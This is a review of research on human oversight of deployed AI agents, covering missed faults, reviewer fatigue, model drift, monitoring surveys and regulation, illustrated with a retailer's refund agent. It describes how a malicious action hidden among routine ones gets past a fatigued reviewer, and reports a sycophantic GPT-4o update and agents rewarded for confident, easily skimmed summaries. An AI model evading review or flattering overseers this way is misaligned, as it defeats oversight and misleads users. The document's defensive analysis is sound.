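These experiments mostly measure whether people check at all, but people who oversee AI agents often check in ways that could never find the fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the tests missed. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

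The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent faults. Participants missed or failed to fix the fault in 43 of them, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The retailer therefore can't tell how well its graders are doing by asking how confident they are.

By following what participants did, the researchers could see where the checking broke down:

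| How far the checking got | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the automatic tests | 65 |
| A check related to the task's particular requirements | 40 |
| Evidence that showed the fault | 35 |
| Recognition of the fault | 30 |
| A successful fix | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, for a total of 28. The largest losses came early, when participants reran an example they already had or asked the agent to "check" its own work. In five tasks, they had the evidence on the screen and misread it.

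In one task similar to the retailer's business, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example did not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A participant had to think to test a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. The retailer's graders likewise need a list of specific checks, such as whether the item was inside the returns period and whether the customer had already received a refund for it.

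Knowledge of the work mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. By analogy, an experienced refunds clerk may be a better overseer than an AI enthusiast from another department.

Seeing their own mistakes may have helped participants fix more faults. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice might explain part of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make participants more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Dissanayake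 and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure.

The retailer's alarm is set as if graders judge every conversation correctly, so missed errors would badly delay it. If graders caught only 40% of errors, about the success rate in this experiment, a true error rate of 3% would look like 1.2%. An alarm set at 12 errors a day would then take about 50 days to go off instead of 1.2 days. The retailer could lower the limit if it knew what share of errors its graders missed, but it may not know, especially if their attention faded after it set the limit.

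The 40% is only an illustration. Success in the experiment varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### How many approvals a person can handle

People who miss faults in six tasks may do worse after hundreds. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates approval fatigue. It starts from 125 actions that a coding agent might take, which Turan labelled by hand as safe, needing approval or forbidden. A language model scores each action's risk, and actions above a chosen score go to a human reviewer.

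The reviewer is a formula rather than a person. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further review, and from the 65th onwards catches only one dangerous action in five.

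More oversight can therefore make the simulated system less safe. With C at 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, but 42% got through when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. Sending the reviewer even fewer made the system less safe again, because too many dangerous actions skipped review. With C at 50, the safest share to send for review rose to 72%.

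The same formula shows why the retailer shouldn't ask people to approve everything. An approver who read 500 conversations a day would catch about 27% of the wrong refunds, because they would read most of the conversations when their reliability was at its lowest. An approver who received only the 40 largest refunds would catch about 94% of the wrong ones among them. The retailer would have to rely on its daily sample to find errors in the rest.

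Attackers can also exploit reviewer fatigue. Turan hid one malicious action behind a stream of routine ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, the malicious one got through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. When the system sent 26%, the reviewer kept catching the malicious action until about 100 routine actions came before it. A fraudster might similarly file dozens of small, honest-looking claims before a large false one.

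The simulation does not measure how quickly real people tire. Turan says the result follows from the assumed formula and recommends a human study to replace it. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never takes a break. The numbers 25 and 0.02 should therefore not be used to set staffing levels, but the qualitative point holds whenever reviewers become less reliable as their workload grows.

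### When oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI agents erodes the skills that oversight depends on. Unlike tiredness, this loss does not go away with a night's sleep. Their argument builds on the "irony of automation", described by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases it can't handle. At the retailer, a clerk who used to decide 50 refund claims a day and now approves the agent's decisions will slowly forget how to judge an awkward claim.

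They also describe how the damage could compound. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. If tired overseers approve whatever reads well, training may reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, and such summaries make careless approval even more likely.

The position paper draws on earlier research, and the evidence for its central claim is uneven. Decades of work on automation support the idea that people lose skill and awareness when they stop doing a task. The evidence specific to AI agents is newer. It includes many personal accounts from programmers and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, a task quite different from approving refunds.

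One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise a series of actions as it carries them out, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. This is plausible, but only studies that follow the same overseers over a long period could settle it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with an explanation.

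Their most practical remedy is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. Each month, the retailer could mix 50 invented conversations with wrong refunds into the graders' samples, and leave them out of the count that triggers the alarm. If the graders caught only 20, the owner would know that when they found six real errors in a day, there were probably about 15. With so few planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 28% to 54%, but even that rough estimate would be enough to show that the alarm limit was wrong. After a run of misses, a grader could take a break, retrain or change tasks.

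Another remedy is rotation. Staff could spend part of each week deciding refund claims without the agent, which would keep their skills up and give them a rest from approving. The retailer can rotate its graders and approvers while keeping the same long-term owner, who could also decide some claims unaided every month to keep their own skills up. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest compulsory breaks and dropping productivity targets that reward people for approving quickly.

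These measures have drawbacks. Tracking how quickly each person approves and how often they disagree with the agent is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to discipline people. Staff might also learn to recognise planted errors and look only for those. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the risks of surveillance and gaming, and they have not tested the combination of remedies they propose.

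### From the laboratory to a manager's job

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives some reason for optimism. It reports an experiment in which people spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

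Forecasters judged on their accuracy had an average score of 0.28 (lower is better), compared with 0.41 for forecasters who were not accountable for anything. But the unaccountable forecasters also had no training or feedback, which could have made them less accurate. The lack of feedback might explain the gap, but the lack of training probably doesn't, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for accuracy scored 0.27.

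The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to different kinds of accountability, which allows a fairer comparison. Those who answered for their results scored 0.28, those who answered for following a good method scored 0.33, and those who answered for a mixture of the two scored 0.30. Forecasters who answered for their method were better at sharing knowledge that helped other people.

This suggests the retailer should judge the owner mainly on results, such as the number of wrong refunds and the time taken to stop a fault, rather than on whether they held every scheduled review. It should also ask the owner for written reasons, which would help the deputy and the next owner. But Chang and colleagues' forecasters predicted events that nobody expected them to control, and they learned the outcome of several questions a month. A model owner may see only two serious faults a year, which is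 too few to learn much from.

Rare faults also make it harder to apply the flight simulations to owners. In the simulations, the aid failed to announce six events in about an hour, whereas an owner may go months without a real fault, and their attention would presumably fade more in that time. Unlike the students, though, an owner can hire graders, change the alarm, ask a colleague for help or restrict what the agent may do. An owner's job and reputation are also at stake, although the results with pilots suggest that professionals don't automatically check more when told they are accountable.

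None of these experiments compared deployments that had one owner with deployments that had several. A company with 200 deployments could do so by assigning a single owner to 100 of them at random and leaving the rest with shared teams. It could give both groups the same monitoring and powers, plant the same harmless test faults in each, and compare their response times after a year.

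## How deployed models go wrong, and what companies report: measurements and surveys

The retailer's fault began on the day the provider updated the model, but many faults start differently. A model may lose accuracy over months as customers change, fail within weeks because of a sudden event, or give wrong answers because another system has stopped sending it the right data. Researchers have tracked such faults in a small number of deployments and simulations. Surveys cover many more companies but record only what managers know and choose to report.

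### Gradual decline

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how models lose accuracy with age. They took 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices, and used four standard types of model to make predictions from each. For every combination of dataset and model, they simulated thousands of deployments. In each one, they trained the model on a year of data, measured its error at launch, and measured it again after a random amount of time. They divided the later error by the error at launch, so a result of 2 meant that the error had doubled.

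The models got worse in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though Vela and colleagues had chosen records without abrupt changes. Some declined slowly, but one neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then failed quickly. A simpler model remained accurate on the same data. A company therefore can't tell when its model will fail just by monitoring the data for changes.

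The 91% figure is easy to misuse. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide to using AI in pathology departments, points out that the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will get worse. Vela and colleagues studied small forecasting models in simulated use, which have little in common with a language model that answers customers.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides more direct evidence from four AI systems in daily use, followed for 18 to 24 months in a large healthcare organisation. System A predicts which hospital patients will soon need intensive care, and system B predicts sepsis. System C helps doctors in outpatient clinics make diagnoses, and system D uses scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and nobody changed the models during that time.

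Kopanitsa measured two things. AUROC describes how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* describes whether the predicted risks are right, so that about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Statisticians check it by fitting a line between the predicted risk p and the actual risk q:

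ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

In a perfectly calibrated model, the slope b is 1 and the intercept a is 0. A slope below 1 means the model's predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC after the first six months | Slope before launch | Slope after the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
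| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D (scans) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually worsened first. During its first six months in use, system A still ranked patients almost as well as before launch, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its calibration slope had already fallen to 0.88. Later the slope was 0.71 and the intercept −0.36. If both figures come from the same fitted line, a patient whose risk the system put at 80% had an actual risk of about 65%.

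This matters to any company that uses a model's confidence to decide which cases a person should handle. If the retailer lets its agent pay a refund only when the agent is at least 90% confident, and the agent becomes overconfident, more wrong refunds will pass the same limit.

Four systems in one organisation can't show how common such declines are. Kopanitsa also left out systems that engineers retrained during the period, so a company that retrains its models might see smaller declines. But *From model failure to system harm* reports a similar pattern in a larger deployment, a model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally. The model produced more false positives over time, and its positive predictions became less reliable.

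Models don't always get worse. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, software that looks for blood clots in the lungs found 84.6% of them in one check and 90.9% in a later one. But it analysed only 46 scans in the first check and 40 in the second, so the improvement could easily be chance.

### A sudden change in the world

Sometimes the world changes suddenly. For example, a postal strike might bring a retailer thousands of claims for late parcels in a week. The best measurements come from hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic.

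*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that estimates each emergency patient's chance of admission. Adding these chances together gives a forecast of how many beds the hospital will need. The researchers trained the model on 133,814 visits to an Australian emergency department in 2016 and 2017, and tested it on the 455,496 visits of the next six years.

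The model's AUROC averaged 0.875 over the six years, slightly better than the 0.860 it scored on the original data. But its bed forecasts were wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day, at a hospital that admitted about 62 emergency patients daily. The model performed worst in the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave.

Retraining the model every six months reduced the average error to 4.0 beds, while retraining every three months gave an error of 4.5. Williams and colleagues suggest that retraining didn't help more partly because each new version was trained on all the earlier records as well as the latest ones, so the records reflecting a recent change made up only a small part of the data.

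An alarm on the inputs would have been of little use here. Williams and colleagues calculated the population stability index, which gave so many false alarms in Singh's tests, for the patients' main complaints. It was above 0.25, the usual threshold for a large shift, in all but one of the 24 quarters. The model still performed well in 2018, so staff relying on this alarm would have had years to learn to ignore it before the serious decline. The hospital did not use the forecasts to manage its beds, so the figures don't measure the harm the errors would have done.

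### Broken input data

A model can also fail when neither it nor its customers have changed. Suppose the retailer's delivery company changes the format of its tracking data, and every delivery date in the order system goes blank. The agent may then treat every order as undelivered and refund customers who already have their goods.

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call such problems silent failures because they harm users without causing a software error. Their review of 94 academic and industry sources found that most monitoring focuses on the step where the model produces an answer. None of the sources covered the whole system, from incoming data to business result, so a company that followed any one of them could see that refunds had gone wrong but might struggle to find out why.

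Incomplete data may explain part of the decline in Kopanitsa's hospital systems. Over time, the systems more often made predictions without recent vital signs, laboratory results or notes that staff had not yet finished. In system A, poor calibration was about eight times as strongly associated with missing inputs as with changes in patient demographics. But a third factor, such as a busier ward, could have caused both the missing inputs and the poor calibration.

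Software can also detect missing data immediately. Doctors' confirmed diagnoses for system C took two to eight weeks to arrive, but software could count the system's empty fields on the day of each prediction. The retailer should therefore count blank delivery dates every hour. It should still have people grade refunds, because checks on inputs miss some changes, as in Solozobov's card-fraud tests.

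Automatic tests can pass throughout a silent failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines such failures in one AI agent system with 4,286 automatic tests and 827 governance checks. Nearly all of them passed during most of the incidents, and the most successful way to find a failure was for a person to look at the product as a user would. These results are partly due to the choice of cases, because the researchers studied failures that the tests had missed. The finding supports giving somebody at the retailer an hour each week to pose as a customer, though it doesn't mean that tests are useless.

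The same team had a language model criticise the previous day's output. The model found real faults, including an invented statement, but it also had two bugs and at one point wrongly reported that text was missing. A company that uses a model as a monitor therefore has to oversee that model too.

### Updates from the provider

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT app, is a well-documented example of an update going wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and tried too hard to please them. It also encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

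Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so it had no figures to support their impression. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

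The company's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem, although each had looked helpful alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A business could miss a similar fault because customers may rate it well. For example, an update that made the retailer's agent more agreeable might lead it to grant doubtful refunds and get better customer ratings as a result.

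By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took roughly three days to detect the problem, and the whole episode lasted about five. A business that reviewed its use of ChatGPT on one day each quarter would have had about a 1 in 18 chance of holding that review during those five days.

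OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it beforehand, so an owner who ran extra checks only after an announcement would have run none. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

This single incident in a consumer app can't show how often updates harm business deployments, but companies that build agents report related problems. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* and found that new models can break an agent designed around an older one, even when the new model is more capable. One team kept old models running alongside the new ones for this reason. Most teams also avoided training models on their own data, partly because they would have to repeat the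 work after each upgrade.

In a survey of 27 AI product companies for *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging them. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that some businesses would have trouble noticing a harmful update even if the provider told them its date.

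### How companies check models after launch

Pan and colleagues also asked developers how they check their agents. Of the 31 who answered for a system in use or in a pilot, 74% relied on people to judge whether its output was correct, and 52% used another model as a judge. All the interviewed teams that used a model this way also had human reviewers. Some of these teams sent doubtful answers to experts and checked a random sample of the confident ones, which is similar to what the retailer would need to do.

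Most developers also limited how much their agents did on their own. In 68% of the 60 systems for which developers answered, the agent took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened. Some teams let their agents read company systems but not change them. The developers volunteered, often through the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as estimates for all companies. The survey closed in October 2025, so developers may allow their agents more freedom now.

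The research offers companies little help in choosing a monitoring method. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation of it, 24 report tests outside live use, and only nine evaluate it in a running service. Much of the evidence on monitoring generative AI consists of vendors' claims. A retailer that buys a monitoring tool should therefore test it with planted errors, just as it would test its graders.

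Larger surveys suggest that many companies do little monitoring. The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) includes a survey of 612 banks, lenders and other financial firms that the central bank supervises, which hold close to 90% of the sector's assets. In early 2025, 127 of them were using or developing AI. Customer support was the most common use. Among these 127 firms:

| Practice | Share of firms |
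|---|---|
| Retrained models periodically | 37% |
| Had a person in the loop | 28% |
| Monitored for drift | 21% |
| Kept audit logs | 18% |
| Monitored performance in real time | 14% |
| Carried out regular audits | 14% |

Only 21% of the firms monitored their models for drift, but 37% retrained them on a schedule. At least 16% therefore replaced models without knowing whether the old ones had got worse. About a third checked their models for bias, but only during development. Only about a quarter of respondents had a formal process for dealing with AI failures.

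These figures may overstate the problem. Many of the firms used simple rule-based systems, which need less monitoring for drift than models that learn from data, and some were still developing their first model. But the firms were answering their own regulator, so they had a reason to describe their controls generously. The survey is strong evidence that live monitoring was uncommon in Indian finance in early 2025, but weaker evidence about retailers elsewhere in late 2026.

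Monitoring may also be nobody's main job. In *AlphaEval*'s survey, 70% of the companies left testing to developers as a side task. The question was about testing rather than ownership, so a company could have a named owner and still give this answer. But an owner who depends on developers' spare time for test results will probably get fewer of them when the developers are busy.

### The Sinch survey

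Sinch, which sells messaging, voice and email services to businesses, reports in *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) that 74% of companies with an AI customer service agent in live use had shut one down or gone back to an earlier version because of a governance failure. About 31% said the main reason was a leak of personal or customer data, 21% cited false statements or a risk to the brand, and 17% cited a lack of records showing what had happened.

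Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes a January 2026 survey of 2,527 directors, vice-presidents and top executives in ten countries. All worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees and were responsible for using AI to communicate with customers. An independent firm recruited them. This is a large sample of the right people, although they gave their own accounts rather than company records.

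News coverage made the result sound broader than it was. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reported that three-quarters of companies had rolled back or shut down an agent, but also that only about two-thirds of those surveyed had one running. If the 74% applies only to that group, just under half of all surveyed companies had rolled back or shut down an agent.

The question was also whether a rollback had ever happened, so a company that paused one agent for an hour counts the same as one that permanently shut down five. The survey therefore shows that rollbacks are common among large companies, but not how much harm the faults did or how long they lasted. By region, the share of companies reporting a rollback ranged from 63% in North America to 83% in Asia and the Pacific.

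### Why companies with mature safeguards report more rollbacks

Among companies that called their safeguards "fully mature", the rate was 81%. Sinch thinks this is most likely because these companies monitor their agents better and find failures that others miss. If so, the figure would support continuous monitoring. But these companies might also report more rollbacks because they have more agents, or worse ones.

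Suppose each agent has a chance f of developing a serious fault, the company has a chance d of noticing it, and it always rolls back an agent when it notices one. The chance that a company with n agents has had at least one rollback is:

P = 1 − (1 − f × d)^n

Suppose also that 30% of the companies called their safeguards fully mature. The rate among the others must then have been 71% to give 74% overall. With invented values for f, d and n, three different explanations produce exactly the same gap:

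| Companies | Agents each | Agents that develop a serious fault | Faults the company notices | Companies with a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less mature safeguards | 3 | 50% | 68% | 71% |
| Mature, with more agents | 4 | 50% | 68% | 81% |
| Mature, with better monitoring | 3 | 50% | 85% | 81% |
| Mature, with worse agents | 3 | 62.5% | 68% | 81% |

One extra agent per company would be enough to explain the difference, and Sinch's data makes this plausible. In financial services, a company's likelihood of being at the most advanced level of deployment doubled with each step up in the maturity of its safeguards. A company at that level probably has more agents, or has run them for longer, and so has had more opportunities for a rollback. However, financial companies as a whole had a below-average rollback rate of 69%, so wider use of agents doesn't always come with more rollbacks.

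The failure could also have come before the safeguards. A company might have improved its safeguards after a data leak forced it to shut down an agent, then reported both in January 2026. Better monitoring would then have played no part in finding the failure.

Sinch's *The visibility gap that's dividing leaders* (2026) offers some support for the company's reading. In this part of the survey, 78% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of leaders in areas such as marketing and finance. People closer to the systems apparently know about more failures. But leaders can hear about a rollback afterwards without having noticed the fault that made it necessary, and only noticing the fault would show that monitoring works.

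The gap between technical and business leaders also raises doubts about the ratings. If technical leaders were more likely to call their safeguards mature, the 81% would partly reflect who answered. This couldn't explain the whole difference, because even if every respondent were a typical technical leader, the figure would be only 78%. Still, "fully mature" clearly means different things to different people. In healthcare, 36% of top executives called their safeguards fully mature, but only 18% of the directors and managers who build them did.

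Sinch has a commercial interest in the conclusion as well. *Infrastructure is where the race gets decided* names satisfaction with communications infrastructure, which Sinch sells, as the best predictor of success with AI agents. Sinch's chief product officer also told ITPro that this infrastructure should provide many of the safety systems that companies now build themselves. Sinch commissioned the survey but says it did not direct the findings. Its interest is a better reason to question its explanation of the 81% than to doubt the count of rollbacks.

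Better monitoring probably explains some of the difference, since a company can't respond to a fault it hasn't found. To learn how much, researchers would need to know how many agents each company ran, for how long, and whether an alarm, an employee or a customer revealed each fault. They could then compare detection delays and yearly rollbacks per agent between companies with different kinds of monitoring. The retailer can record the same facts about its own agent.

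### Whether companies can stop an agent

Forecasts often appear next to survey results but are a different kind of evidence. IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem* reports a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 40% of companies will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance failures. Gartner blames companies for applying the same rules to every agent, which restricts some too much and others too little. This is plausible, but the 40% is a forecast and doesn't measure how many agents have failed so far.

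Such forecasts can be very inaccurate. Kiteworks, which sells data security software, predicted that 60% of organisations in 2026 would have no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. When it surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, the figure was 79%, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks has an interest in drawing attention to weak controls, but security staff are well placed to know whether their organisation has tested a shutdown.

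Few organisations have a tested way to stop an agent, yet 74% of the companies with live agents in Sinch's survey had already shut one down or rolled one back. The surveys asked different people about different kinds of agent, which could explain part of the contrast. A rollback is also much easier than a real-time stop. Engineers can restore an earlier version over a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, without any control that would block the next wrong refund within seconds.

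## What regulators ask for: owners, reviews and stop controls in the rules

Bank supervisors asked for model owners, regular reviews and the power to restrict a model long before companies began using AI agents. Their rules reflect what they concluded from inspecting many firms, including some whose failures never became public. The rules can't show whether a control works, because regulators rarely impose one on only some firms and compare the results. The American agencies say they relied on "supervisory experience and industry feedback", and neither their guidance nor India's cites an experiment on owners or reviews.

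Rules are also partly negotiated. Banks comment on drafts and complain about costs, so a regulator may drop a useful requirement because it was expensive, or keep a useless one because nobody objected. Most of the rules below don't apply to a retailer, but it can use them as a list of controls that experienced supervisors thought worth asking for.

### The United States replaces its 2011 guidance

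For fifteen years, American banks followed the *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it in 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It described the job of a model owner and called for monitoring from the day a model went into use and a review of every model at least once a year.

In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the guidance that calls for "effective challenge" from people with enough standing to bring about change. According to the consultancy Patomak's note for banks, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the agencies deleted the term "model owner", the annual review and the explicit duties of boards of directors. The two official texts confirm this. The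 new guidance still advises banks to make clear which individuals are responsible for key activities, but it lets each bank decide how often to carry out checks.

The new guidance also has less force. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes itself as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

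Because the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, it would not cover a bank's version of the retailer's support agent. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve leaves the controls for such tools to each bank's risk management, so the bank must still control its agent but has to work out how. The 2011 guidance would not have fit well either, because it covered systems with a quantitative output, such as a credit score, and a support agent mostly produces sentences and actions.

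The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that, after fifteen years of experience and advances in technology, the agencies changed the guidance to clarify their principles and let each bank match its controls to its size and the risk of its models. The law firm Davis Polk reports that many people found the old guidance too prescriptive but unclear in important places, and that examiners had long treated it as if it were law. It also quotes the agencies' aim "to reduce unnecessary burden".

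These complaints are mostly about enforcement, and don't show that owners or annual reviews are useless. The annual review was a fairly light requirement on paper. The Federal Reserve wanted banks to check each year whether a model was working as intended and whether earlier validation was still sufficient, and a bank could simply confirm that both were true. It called full validation at a fixed interval only "generally good practice". In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require small community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests some people had read it that way.

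It is reasonable to argue for keeping a fixed review date, because a bank that schedules reviews by risk can misjudge a model's risk or miss a change in it. For example, a bank might rate a model as unimportant because it handles 20 loans a month, and a year later the model might handle 2,000. A yearly review would probably reveal this even if nobody had thought about the model since. The 2026 guidance addresses the problem by suggesting that banks keep watching for conditions that would make a minor model important, but this depends on somebody remembering to look.

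The agencies said in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Regulators use such requests to collect views and evidence before deciding what to do, so the request would not itself set any rules for banks' AI agents.

### India's draft and final guidance

India's central bank covered generative AI and agents in the same guidance as older models. A committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), whose survey had found little live monitoring among financial firms, made 26 recommendations in August 2025. It wanted each firm's board to approve an AI policy, and firms to govern AI throughout its use, improve incident reporting and tell customers when they are dealing with AI. But one of its seven principles was "Innovation over Restraint", and it also recommended a more tolerant approach to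 compliance for low-risk AI.

In June 2026, the RBI (2026) asked for comments on a draft, which it traced back to this report and to a 2024 draft on credit models. RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) was much more specific than the committee's summary. Its 64 paragraphs covered model owners, validators, continuity plans and kill switches. Its definition of a model was broad enough to include a spreadsheet that a lender used to set interest rates.

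The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that it gives firms much more freedom than the draft but still makes boards accountable for how their firms use models. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, adds details on approvals and on AI that can act by itself. The main changes were:

| Subject | Draft, June 2026 | Final guidance, December 2026 |
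|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any tool with a material effect on decisions | Excludes purely rule-based systems |
| Approval of high-risk models | A risk committee of the board | A committee of senior managers |
| Use before validation | Validation comes first | Possible in exceptional cases, with controls |
| Records of retired models | At least ten years | Each firm sets its own period |
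| AI that can act by itself | Autonomy counts towards a model's risk rating | Extra safeguards, including human oversight and checks on outputs |
| Kill switches | Part of human oversight | Kept, with no standard design |

The requirement for human oversight remained after the consultation. According to Mint, firms still need to be able to override or shut down a model, review its outputs regularly and prevent staff from relying on it blindly. They must also handle complaints about customer-facing models, and must not use a model that harms consumers.

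But the RBI did not define an adequate kill switch, even though some commenters had asked for uniform standards. So a lender can't learn from the guidance whether its switch should work in a second or an hour, or whether it must stop every action or only payments. The RBI also set no implementation date. The final text is good evidence that the RBI considers a stop control important, but firms could reach very different views of what they must do and by when.

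Neither Mint nor Kumari mentions the draft's definition of a model owner, its list of fallbacks or its option for customers to switch to a person. A lender should check the final guidance before assuming these still apply.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law and covers many industries. Its main duties on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools that screen job applicants or assess whether a person can repay a loan. The retailer's support agent would probably not count as high-risk, but software the retailer used to choose its staff probably would.

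Article 14 is mainly about design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. These people must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, the business that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following financial law's rules on internal governance, so for banks the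 Act partly relies on the kind of supervision described above.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and lending. A company should therefore check the current date for its own system.

The American, Indian and European texts differ considerably on the four decisions a company has to make:

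| Text | Owner | Frequency of checks | Stop control | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 | A model owner with "ultimate accountability" | Ongoing monitoring and a review at least yearly | Control staff can restrict a model's use | A plan for losing a vendor's model |
| US guidance, 2026 | Individuals responsible for key activities | Depends on the model and its risk | Limits on use are one possible control | None specified |
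| Indian draft, June 2026 | "An individual or function" | Ongoing monitoring and a yearly review of each model's risk rating | Override, suspension or kill switch | Staff, a substitute or a back-up |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Competent people with authority to oversee | Monitoring with no fixed interval | A stop button or similar procedure | Providers may include back-up plans |

### A person or a department

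None of these texts clearly requires one named person to answer for each deployment. The 2011 American guidance came closest by giving the model owner "ultimate accountability" for how a model was used and how well it performed, and making the owner responsible for getting it validated and approved. But it described ownership as a role for a bank's business side and did not require a single employee to hold it.

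The Indian draft more explicitly allowed a whole function to be the owner. It also gave the owner a smaller job, limited to making sure that the model's design and documentation suited its intended use and coordinating the work at each stage. The lender, as a company, remained accountable for the model's results. Canada's Guideline E-23 also describes the owner as a coordinator.

There are practical reasons for this, since a department still exists after its manager resigns, and a regulator can fine a company more easily than it can judge which employee made a mistake. But if the retailer named its customer service department as the owner, it could end up with the shared inbox that nobody reads. The Indian draft offered a partial solution by requiring lenders to list the owner of every model in an inventory. A company that keeps such an inventory can add the name of the person on duty.

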